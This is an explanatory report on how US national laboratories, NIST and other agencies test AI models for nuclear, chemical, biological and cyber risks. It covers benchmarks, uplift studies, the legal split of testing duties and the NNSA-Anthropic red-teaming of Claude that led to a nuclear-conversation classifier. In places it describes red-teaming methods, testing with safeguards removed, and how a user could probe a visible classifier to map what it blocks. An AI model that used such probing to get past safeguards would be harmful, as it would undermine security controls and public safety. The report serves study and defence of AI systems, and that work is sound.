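# How US national laboratories develop tests for AI risks in particular domains

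## What are the national laboratories, and what is a domain-specific AI evaluation?

The national laboratories are 17 research institutions that belong to the US Department of Energy (DOE). Some, such as Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, began in the Second World War as part of the effort to build the atomic bomb. Today the laboratories work on nuclear weapons, particle physics, chemistry, biology, supercomputing and energy, and several have recently begun to test AI systems. Their staff ask, for example, whether a chatbot could help an amateur make a biological weapon, or whether a utility could safely let an AI system help operate a power grid.

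A domain-specific evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do in one field of risk, or of how it fails there. Such a test needs people who know that field. Companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier models), such as Anthropic and OpenAI, generally know much less about warheads or power stations than about AI.

### Who owns and runs the laboratories

The government owns most of the laboratories, and outside contractors run 16 of the 17. Those 16 are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, describes as meeting a long-term research need that neither government staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as well. The government operates the other one, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, according to a list from the NLDC (2021), the council of laboratory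 directors.

A commission that reviewed the laboratory system for the Department of Energy (2015) said that the government decides what work is to be done, and the laboratory supplies the experts, facilities and management to carry it out. The contractor that runs a laboratory may be a university (Stanford runs the SLAC accelerator laboratory), a nonprofit or a company. Its fee is on average under 3.5% of the laboratory's yearly operating costs, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Laboratory Policy*.

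FFRDC status matters for AI testing because an FFRDC may see sensitive government data and companies' proprietary data that an ordinary contractor would not. In return, as Gallo explains, federal rules require it to work objectively and independently, to stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, and to disclose its activities fully to its sponsoring agency. It may not use its privileged access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. A developer has reason to care about these terms when it lends out an unreleased model, which is a valuable trade secret.

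Ten of the laboratories report to DOE's Office of Science. Three report to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within DOE: Los Alamos in New Mexico, Lawrence Livermore in California, and Sandia, which has sites in both states. The other four report to other DOE offices. According to Gallo's figures, the three NNSA laboratories spent about $10.7 billion of federal research money in fiscal year 2024, half the total for DOE's 16 FFRDC laboratories. Ames Laboratory, the smallest, spent $39 million.

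Their main job also differs from that of the rest. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2024) gives their primary mission as research to design, simulate and sustain nuclear weapons. Los Alamos and Livermore designed the nuclear part of every US warhead, while Sandia engineers weapon components and systems, including electronics that withstand radiation. About 33,000 people at the three sites worked on the weapons mission in 2022. NNSA also has the task of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and responding to terrorists who have a nuclear or radiological device. That second task is closer to what an AI tester wants to know, namely how somebody without a state's resources might go about it and where they would get stuck. (The division between weapons laboratories and the others isn't clean. Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest, both under the Office of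 Science, do national security work too.)

### What they can bring to an AI test

The *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 U.S. Senate bill that did not become law, lists a workforce of over 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, 34 user facilities (large shared instruments and computers that outside scientists can apply to use), and both classified and unclassified supercomputing.

For nuclear questions, the hardest thing to get is permission to see the data. Restricted Data is the legal category of classified information on nuclear weapons and special nuclear material, the plutonium and enriched uranium that can fuel them. Only people with the right clearance and a need to know may see it, and the weapons laboratories employ many of them. Weapons scientists could also run simulation codes on supercomputers to check whether a design proposed by a model would work, and a classified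 supercomputer can hold both the model and its answers without a leak.

Wet laboratories, where people handle living samples and chemicals, let researchers observe what a person can do with an AI assistant. Simulations of the power grid let researchers test an AI system without risking a mistake that would black out a real city. *Department of Energy's Artificial Intelligence (2024)* lists adversarial testing against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats and against cyber threats to the grid, along with AI testbeds, but describes them only in outline. Having this equipment does not mean that a laboratory has used it to test a particular model.

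### The main forms of evaluation

An evaluation is a procedure for learning something about an AI system. It consists of tasks, the conditions under which the system attempts them, and a rule for judging the results. Four forms are common in the laboratories' field.

A **benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A recent example is DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that the company Scale AI built with the AI testing center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The center was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026, and some US government pages now use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, DualChem has 600 expert-written questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier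 models on it. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model answered roughly 67% correctly.

Benchmarks are cheap to repeat and make it easy to compare models. But if the questions get onto the internet, a later model may have trained on them, and its score then partly measures memory. Scale held its data back for this reason, and MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a NIST program that also tests models on hidden datasets. Secrecy doesn't solve the deeper problem of construct validity, the term Keller, Steed and Bergman use in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* for whether a test measures what people say it measures. In their example, people easily mistake accuracy on mathematics questions for mathematical reasoning. NIST's draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*,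 says that automated benchmarks cannot meet every purpose of evaluation and recommends them particularly where time, expertise or money is short.

**Red teaming** is open-ended testing in which experts probe a system for harmful outputs or weaknesses and change their approach as they learn. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, treats red teaming as separate from benchmarking and does not cover it. A red team can prove that a weakness exists by finding it, but a few successes aren't enough to estimate how often ordinary users would run into the same problem. Failing to find a weakness proves little, because another team with different methods or one more week might have succeeded.

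An **uplift study** measures how much an AI system improves people's performance on a task. Researchers give one group the AI system and another group only a resource such as the internet, then compare how well each does. This method comes closest to answering the question that worries governments, but it is slow and expensive. Uplift also has no agreed definition. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts a broad usage from the research organization RAND, which counts any gain in human performance from AI, with the UK AI Safety Institute's, which concerns help to bad actors in causing real-world harm. A large uplift under one definition might not count under the other. NIST is trying to make uplift studies more consistent, and on November 24, 2026, it opened a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) to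 public comment.

Finally, evaluators can run an **adversarial test in a testbed**, a controlled computing or physical environment. They might place an AI system inside a replica of a control network, attack it or feed it false readings, and record what breaks. Unlike a quiz, this kind of test shows consequences. But the results apply to the real network only to the extent that the replica resembles it, and the test covers only the attacks that evaluators thought to try.

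### Why a science benchmark does not answer a domain question

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) describe trying out a routine molecular biology exercise at Los Alamos, in which volunteers had help from an AI assistant in getting the harmless laboratory bacterium *E. coli* to make proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. A model trained on enough biology can recite the protocol, and a benchmark would give it full marks, but a beginner with that protocol still has to find the right machine and work out how to use it. An early version of the assistant kept telling volunteers to press a red button that the equipment did not have.

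*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, run outside the national laboratories, of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. Half could use the internet, and half could also use the frontier models of mid-2025, which already outscored experts on some biology benchmarks. In the AI group 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group got further through the intermediate steps. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit from AI. The researchers' pooled estimate was a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a plausible range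 from 0.74 to 2.62.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks (2026)*, novices with AI answered computer-based biology questions correctly over 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet. Someone who saw only this result would expect AI to help far more with laboratory work than Hong and colleagues found.

In one of the trial's tasks, assembling pieces of DNA, much of the novices' failure came before any hands-on work, often after wrong advice from the models. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues re-examined the chat logs and notebooks for this task in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026). The original analysis had counted 56 participants in the AI group as having chosen the right materials. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded (41%). Models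 from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes found in the advice, so the trial is weak evidence about how much a current model would help a beginner, though it is still good evidence that benchmark scores can mislead.

Benchmark builders have been making their tests more like real laboratory work. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decision points from real laboratory records and asked AI agents to choose the next experiment. The best agents met about 41% of the grading criteria. This task is harder and more realistic than recalling a protocol, but it still doesn't involve a beginner.

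### Capability, safeguards and reliability

People often say that a model "passed a safety test" without specifying which of three different things was tested.

One thing these evaluations measure is dangerous **capability**, meaning what the model could do for someone who got its full cooperation. Evaluators want to measure this without refusals, because when a model declines to answer a question about nerve agents, they can't tell whether it could have answered. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the center under its earlier name, mentions that developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity (2026)* notes that software tools that let a model plan and act can make it more capable than the bare model, so a test of the bare model may understate the danger.

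Another is the strength of the **safeguards**, meaning the training and filters that are supposed to stop harmful help. To measure this, the tester needs the version of the product that the public gets. *BioTIER (2026)* is a biology benchmark that scores refusals. DualChem examined both matters at once, and Scale found that models that recognized a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases. Strong safeguards on a very capable model may be enough while the developer controls access. They are much less reassuring if someone steals the model or the developer publishes its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because a user can then try to remove the safeguards.

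The remaining one is **reliability**, or whether the model does its job dependably in a sensitive setting, such as advising a grid operator. The worry is that the model could give a wrong answer at a critical time, even if nobody intends any harm.

The same score can be reassuring about one of these and alarming about another. Suppose that a model solves a difficult technical problem in 2% of attempts. It would be useless as an assistant in a control room, but an attacker who can recognize a correct answer can keep asking. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Evaluators of capability therefore care about the best of many attempts, while evaluators of reliability care about the average and the worst. Keller and colleagues list how to tell capability from reliability among the open problems of AI measurement.

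### Why some tests need classified knowledge

Suppose an evaluator asks a model a hundred questions about how a nuclear device works. To score the answers, the evaluator has to know which are true, and public writing about weapons mixes fact with guesswork and error. The evaluator also has to know which true answers matter. Most nuclear physics is in textbooks and doesn't bring anyone much closer to building a bomb, but a few details that weapons programs learned at great expense might. An evaluator who doesn't know those details will tend to weigh all the answers alike, and could fail a model for repeating textbook physics or pass one that revealed an important detail.

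A tester who does know the answers faces a different problem, because the answer key is secret. Sometimes the questions are secret too, even without the answers, because they would show a reader where to look. Publicly confirming that a model answered a question correctly would reveal which of many possible guesses is right.

A model's answers might in principle also be classified, because under the usual reading of the Atomic Energy Act, Restricted Data is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produced it. The U.S. Senate bill listed the ability of AI "to generate information at a given classification level" first among the risks for DOE to study. Testing for this ability requires cleared people who can recognize such information and computers approved to store it. The May 2026 agreements between NIST and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI therefore provide for testing in classified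 environments. The drawback is that outside researchers cannot inspect the questions or check the scores.

Classification is less of an obstacle in much of biology. Romero-Severson and colleagues point out that governments can control nuclear threats by controlling fissile material, whereas biological work uses common equipment and materials, and skill is one of the main barriers. An evaluator can learn a good deal about that barrier by having volunteers with no laboratory experience work with a harmless organism in an ordinary laboratory.

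## Which agency is responsible for testing which AI risk?

No single US agency tests AI models for every kind of risk. NIST, the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary standards, runs unclassified tests and deals with AI developers. DOE holds the nuclear secrets and oversees the national laboratories. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects classified government networks, has expertise in hacking. Presidents and agencies divided the work through executive orders, presidential memoranda and a written agreement. A new president can cancel an executive order or presidential memorandum with a signature, and Donald Trump has canceled two that gave DOE a role in AI testing.

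### The agreement between DOE and NIST

Executive Order 14110, which Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required NIST to work with the Department of Energy (DOE) to make testing environments, such as testbeds, available for the development of safe and trustworthy AI. It also required DOE to fund a research network on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people analyze data without exposing it. The *Memorandum of Understanding* that DOE and NIST later signed lists both duties in its background section. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

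By then the two departments had agreed on who would test what. Geraldine Richmond, DOE's under secretary for science and innovation, signed the memorandum of understanding on July 22, 2024. Jill Hruby, the head of NNSA, and Laurie Locascio, the director of NIST, signed in August. They planned to announce it within 30 days, but the Department of Energy's announcement, *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), came on October 30. The memorandum covers both proprietary and open frontier models and divides the work as follows.

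| Task | DOE and its laboratories | Commerce, through NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological threats | Lead unclassified and classified tests | No testing role stated |
| Chemical and biological threats | Perform unclassified and classified tests, before and after a model's release | Leads unclassified tests |
| Cyber threats, autonomy and loss of control | No testing role stated | Leads unclassified tests |
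| Effects on public safety, the economy and society | No testing role stated | Leads unclassified tests |
| Access to developers' models | Use the access that Commerce obtains | Leads negotiations on behalf of both departments |
| Computing | Share testbeds, including supercomputers and classified cloud systems | Asks DOE for access |
| Guidance | Adapt NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to fields they know well, such as CBRN | Continues general research on managing AI risk |

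(Autonomy here means a model's ability to act for long stretches without human direction. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a system.)

Commerce and DOE overlap in chemistry and biology, where Commerce leads unclassified tests and DOE also performs them. This could work well if Commerce draws up a plan and a DOE laboratory runs some of the tests in it. But the memorandum does not define "lead" or "perform," so DOE could just as well write its own questions about nerve agents and put them to a model that NIST had tested a month earlier. A developer might then receive two different assessments. DOE also performs the classified chemical and biological tests, but no agency leads them. DOE was an easy choice to lead nuclear testing because it already controls nuclear secrets. Knowledge of pathogens and poisons is spread much more widely, among the health, defense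 and homeland security departments as well as DOE.

Commerce leads unclassified cyber tests, but the memorandum does not assign classified ones to any agency, which leaves a gap in the table. NSA was the obvious candidate to lead the classified tests, but it did not sign the memorandum.

Commerce's role in negotiating access to models gives NIST some influence over what the laboratories can test, since an unreleased model has to come from its developer. But the memorandum leaves each department free to work with other organizations, and NNSA has worked directly with Anthropic. DOE can share the results of classified tests only with cleared Commerce staff who need them.

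The memorandum creates no binding obligations and transfers no money or staff. Each department pays its own costs, so any laboratory testing that NIST wants needs separate funding. Laboratory staff take part at the direction of DOE or NNSA, within the laboratories' operating contracts. The agreement expires in August 2029, five years after the final signature, unless the departments renew it. They can end it earlier by mutual consent, and either can withdraw with 30 days' notice.

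### Biden's orders to test, with deadlines

On October 24, 2024, Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), which turned much of this division of responsibility into instructions. It assigned agencies specific tests to build and set deadlines for them.

NIST's AI testing center, then called the AI Safety Institute, became the developers' main point of contact for voluntary testing. Within 180 days, it was to try to test at least two frontier models before their release for their ability to help with cyberattacks, speed up work on chemical or biological weapons, or carry out harmful actions on their own. Biden explicitly left nuclear risk to DOE. NSA became responsible for classified testing of how models could help hackers, which the earlier agreement had not included.

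DOE received the most detailed instructions. Acting mainly through NNSA, it had 120 days to develop the means to test models quickly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risks. It needed computers that could run both classified and unclassified tests and handle Restricted Data, automated tests that staff would keep up to date, and an interface through which human experts could red-team a model. It also had to work out the technical and legal arrangements for moving government, open and proprietary models into the testing facilities.

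Sixty days after that, NNSA was to be able to finish an initial evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it. Testers would examine the model largely unchanged and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training on selected material) or other modifications that might improve its performance. The modified version is closer to what a capable adversary could make of a stolen model. The 30 days began only once NNSA had the model at a suitable classification level, so delays in negotiating with the developer or getting the model onto a secure computer did not count.

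DOE also had to send the President an assessment within 270 days and at least once a year after that. In each assessment, DOE had to summarize each nuclear evaluation, recommend any corrective action (including steps to protect Restricted Data) and say whether it thought the methods were good enough. The instructions did not require DOE to publish any of this.

Biden again named no lead agency for classified chemical and biological tests. DOE, the Department of Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute had 210 days to write a joint roadmap. Within 270 days, DOE was to start a pilot project that would supply experts and secure facilities, while Homeland Security would help to interpret the results. The roadmap had to include safeguards against other people mistaking the tests for weapons development. This is a real risk because, to an outsider, testing how far a model can help with a pathogen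 looks a lot like asking how to make one.

The AI Safety Institute was to collect results from every agency that tested AI systems for safety. Agencies had to share their results within 30 days, as far as classification allowed. If an agency concluded that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would normally tell the developer.

The first of these testing deadlines fell on February 21, 2025, a month after Biden left office, so the Trump administration inherited all of them. It left NSM-25 in force until June 2026.

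### A taskforce with ten laboratories

On November 20, 2024, NIST announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, chaired by the AI Safety Institute, so that the agencies could work together. The original members came from the departments of Defense (including NSA), Energy and Homeland Security, and from the National Institutes of Health. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists the ten participating laboratories: Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River.

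The list includes all three weapons laboratories and several others whose main work is not on weapons. The taskforce covers nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks, as well as critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Members were to develop new tests and benchmarks together and to run joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises.

The announcement doesn't specify which laboratory would handle which risk, what the work would cost or which models the members would test. It is good evidence that ten laboratories agreed to take part, but it doesn't cover what they did afterward. NIST kept the taskforce going after the change of president. On May 4, 2026, it updated its copy of the announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, to report participants from more than ten agencies.

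### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The center that chairs TRAINS has had three names in two years. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to a slide from NIST (2025), CAISI would stay within NIST and serve as industry's main point of contact for testing commercial AI systems. Biden had given the institute the same role.

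NIST removed the word "safety" from other parts of its work too. In 2024 it had gathered companies, universities and other organizations into an AI Safety Consortium, which the laboratories could join under a separate agreement. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST dropped "Safety" from the name in 2026 and narrowed the group's work to six areas, one of them chemical and biological security. NIST was following the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's 2025 statement of AI policy, which recommended that the consortium promote AI development. By then the group had about 280 members, but NIST had published no records of the group's meetings or accomplishments.

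The AI Safety Institute had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that let it see major new models before and after release. CAISI renegotiated these to fit the plan and Lutnick's directives. On May 5, 2026, it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of developers to five, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on models that were still unreleased.

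These agreements give the laboratories a way to help test companies' models. NIST stated that evaluators from across the government may take part in the tests and regularly give feedback through TRAINS. A weapons scientist from Los Alamos could therefore help test a Google model without DOE signing an agreement with Google. NIST did not report that this had happened, and it did not break down the 40 evaluations by subject. The agreements bind only those who sign them, and the Congressional Research Service observed that the original two left out some frontier developers and made no provision for telling the public about the tests.

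The most recent name, CAISSI, came into use after Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on September 29, 2026. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), the order requires agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI" where the law allows.

More importantly, the center has changed what it says it will test. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, its current remit is to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It will also study foreign systems for hidden malicious behavior, and work with DOE and other agencies on methods and tests. The remit does not mention autonomy or loss of control, which the 2024 agreement assigned to Commerce. The words "such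 as" leave room for them, but staff with few resources will presumably start with the listed risks.

CAISI has few resources. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Even Ames, the smallest DOE laboratory, spent nearly four times CAISI's budget in fiscal year 2024. A new director started at the center in April 2026 and left within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

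It's also unclear whom the center answers to. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, but both describe a shift in oversight toward the White House. A move might bring the center more money and attention, but critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress its findings.

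The Associated Press also reported that the center had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress began asking in August why it no longer released reports on the safety of particular systems. CAISSI still releases guidance on how others should run tests. NIST is taking comments on the center's draft guidance about uplift studies until February 22, 2027.

### Executive Order 14409 and the NSA

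In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Section 3 of the order creates a new kind of review for models like Mythos.

The Departments of the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The process had to include a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Defense was to act through the NSA director, and Homeland Security through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. The departments had to consult NIST and several White House officials on both tasks.

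A developer with a powerful new model would go through the framework in roughly this order:

1. The developer asks the government whether the model, which may still be in development, passes the threshold.
2. The NSA director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science and technology adviser, the CISA director and, where appropriate, others in the Defense Department.
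3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
4. The model then goes to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The aim is to let the operators of critical infrastructure, for example, strengthen their defenses early.

Release to the general public can come later still, so the 30 days do not necessarily end at the public launch. The developer may also decline to take part. Trump specified in the section that it does not authorize a mandatory license or permit for releasing a model.

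The three departments had to consult NIST while they designed the process, but the order doesn't list NIST among those the NSA director must consult when making the determination. The order never mentions DOE. A DOE laboratory could still contribute, since the departments are to coordinate with "other agencies, as appropriate", but they don't have to involve one.

This is understandable, because the order is about hacking and NSA has the relevant experts. But it means the government's only formal route for reviewing a model before release depends on a single kind of risk. A model that was outstanding at biology but mediocre at breaking into computers would stay below the threshold, and nobody would have a reason under the order to look at it. CAISI could still test the model if the developer had signed one of its agreements.

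The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes having the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. If the classified test is badly designed, nobody outside the process can notice. The required consultation provides some protection, particularly the consultation with CISA, which has its own cyber specialists. But CISA can only advise, and it helped design the process it would be checking.

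Most of what is publicly known about the framework comes from the government's refusals to discuss it. Officials announced in early August that they had finished it on time. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that they did not publish it and that its benchmarks and thresholds are classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. On October 30 the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. It did so despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government had to list the withheld records, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes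 the list. The framework is a seven-page document dated July 31. The government's grounds for withholding it include an exemption for national security information, which is odd because Constantin reported in August that the framework itself was not classified.

Another 28 of the records are messages sent to developers between June 25 and September 17 that identify trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. They are the best public evidence that the government has put the arrangement into practice, and the earliest were sent a month before the framework was finished. They contain no information about the laboratories. DOE, NSA and NIST were not among the four offices that answered the request.

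The government also had other ways to hold back a model, as events in June showed. On June 12 Commerce used export controls (legal limits on sending sensitive technology abroad) to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and another model, Fable, for almost three weeks. On June 26 OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had asked it to. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues from these events that the framework is voluntary in name only. The think tank is a critic of the administration, and no document shows that OpenAI complied out of fear. Still, a developer that had just seen Commerce force a competitor to withdraw its models would have good reason to agree to a request. Whoever advises the government on a model's risks may therefore have more influence than the text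 of the order implies, but the public record doesn't show whether DOE is among the advisers.

### What remains of the 2024 arrangement

On June 5, 2026, three days after signing the executive order, Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance. This ended the instruction to DOE to develop rapid tests for nuclear risk, along with the 30-day target and the yearly assessment for the President. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) called the memorandum outdated and said it burdened AI adoption with ideological mandates, but did not specifically criticize the nuclear risk testing.

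The replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is mainly about how the armed forces and intelligence agencies can adopt AI quickly and rely on it. NSA and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security, including tests of whether high-security systems conform to requirements and keep working. Such tests seem closer to measuring reliability than to measuring whether a model could help someone build a bomb.

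DOE has several jobs under NSPM-11, but none is explicitly to test models for nuclear risk. Together with NSA and others, it must form partnerships with willing developers to protect advanced AI from theft and other threats. These partnerships may include joint red-teaming. DOE must also develop uses of AI for national security through the Genesis Mission, its program for applying AI to science, and help plan secure computing facilities and a national security "test range" for AI. The memorandum does not mention Commerce or NIST. Trump also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, which may retain a duty to test models for nuclear risk.

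Revoking Executive Order 14110 and rescinding NSM-25 did not end the agreement between DOE and NIST, because the departments signed it under existing laws that let them make such agreements and do such research. By its terms, it runs until 2029. There is no public notice that either side has withdrawn, and no public sign since 2024 that anyone is using the agreement. The two departments still cooperate on AI. In August 2026, NIST joined the Genesis Mission through its centers for AI in manufacturing and in critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026), but this does not show that the testing agreement is active.

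TRAINS was active in May 2026, when NIST wrote about it twice. The next month, Trump rescinded NSM-25, which the taskforce had been set up partly to carry out. NIST has not announced that the taskforce has closed, but there is no public information on whether the same ten laboratories still belong to it or whether it has met since June.

The public documents that apply in December 2026 therefore leave responsibility divided like this:

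| Risk | Responsible agency | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | DOE | The 2024 agreement, which is not binding |
| Chemical and biological, unclassified | CAISSI leads; DOE also tests | CAISSI's remit; the 2024 agreement |
| Chemical and biological, classified | DOE performs tests; no agency leads | The 2024 agreement |
| Cyber, unclassified | CAISSI | CAISSI's remit |
| Cyber, classified | Treasury, NSA and CISA develop the tests; the NSA director makes the determination | Executive Order 14409 |
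| Autonomy and loss of control | Commerce | The 2024 agreement; CAISSI's remit does not mention them |

NSA is the only one of the three agencies whose role in testing models for dangerous abilities is now based on a published presidential order. DOE's lead on nuclear risk seems undisputed, but it is based on an agreement that either side could end within a month. DOE can continue such tests on its own initiative as long as it has the money and developers provide the models.

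The division could soon change again. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and gave it 120 days to recommend the federal government's role in dealing with AI's risks and opportunities. The leaders STL.News named come from intelligence, defense, consumer protection and federal personnel, and none is from DOE.

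## How do the laboratories test AI models for nuclear risk?

The best-documented tests of an AI model for nuclear risk come from a partnership between NNSA and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The partnership began in April 2024, six months before Biden ordered NNSA to build up this kind of testing. Government experts first tried to get dangerous answers out of Claude. The partners then built a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into categories, to spot users of the public version who might be trying to do the same. Anthropic has published figures for the classifier, but the experts' findings about Claude remain secret.

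### Red teaming on a classified system

The work became public in November 2024, when Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that NNSA had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether people could use it to help develop weapons. The pilot was to run until February 2025, which gave NNSA time to test the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well. Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon Web Services, a cloud computing company, to prepare Claude for government use. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

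Since even the questions may be secret, weapons scientists can't type them into a public chatbot. On an approved government system, a scientist can follow up a partly correct answer with a question that draws on classified knowledge, and see whether the model can supply the rest. But the developer can't simply read the transcripts afterward to find out what went wrong.

Anthropic withheld the pilot's findings because of their sensitivity. There is also no public information on how many experts took part, how they judged the answers, or whether they had a version of Claude without its safeguards.

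It isn't public which laboratories took part, either. Anthropic thanked "DOE national laboratories" for their work on the project without naming any, and described the red-teamers as NNSA staff. The three weapons laboratories are the obvious candidates, but that is a guess. (Among its past projects with DOE, Anthropic also lists rolling out Claude at Livermore. It lists this separately from the nuclear work, so it isn't evidence that Livermore tested the model.)

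### Building a classifier without sharing secrets

After a year of red teaming, NNSA knew what a worrying conversation with Claude looked like, but it had to keep some of that knowledge classified. Anthropic had real conversations, but it had to protect its users' privacy. As Anthropic describes it, the two worked around this in four steps:

1. NNSA wrote a list of indicators that separate conversations about developing nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let it give the list to Anthropic.
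2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that can label conversations as they happen.
3. NNSA supplied some example prompts. Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of synthetic (made-up) ones, some concerning and some benign, and ran the classifier on them.
4. NNSA checked the classifier's labels against the right ones. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and the partners repeated the cycle.

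This can work because a sign that someone is after a secret may be much less sensitive than the secret. NNSA has not published its indicators, but an invented example is a user asking how to hide an enrichment plant from inspectors. Any physics student might ask how such plants work, but asking how to hide one suggests something about the user's purpose, and a person without a security clearance can recognize that.

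It also limits the classifier, because Anthropic's staff could build in only what was on the list. If NNSA considered a detail of weapon design too sensitive even to hint at and left it off the list, a conversation about that detail might look like ordinary physics and get through. NNSA could know about this gap but couldn't explain it to Anthropic without revealing the detail.

A developer that used the classifier to visibly block questions would create a related risk, because a patient user could vary the wording, see which versions got blocked, and learn something about what the government considers important. Silent monitoring reveals much less. Anthropic has described its classifier as monitoring traffic, and has not said that users can see when it flags them.

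### What the test results show

Anthropic announced the classifier on August 21, 2025. In testing that Anthropic called preliminary, the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. The test set had more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

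Anthropic did not say how many of the prompts were benign, but the number can be roughly estimated. Let *h* be the share of prompts that were harmful. The classifier correctly labeled 94.8% of the harmful prompts and all of the benign ones, so its overall accuracy was 0.948*h* + (1 − *h*). Setting this equal to 0.962 gives *h* ≈ 0.73. If there were exactly 300 prompts, about 219 were harmful and 81 were benign.

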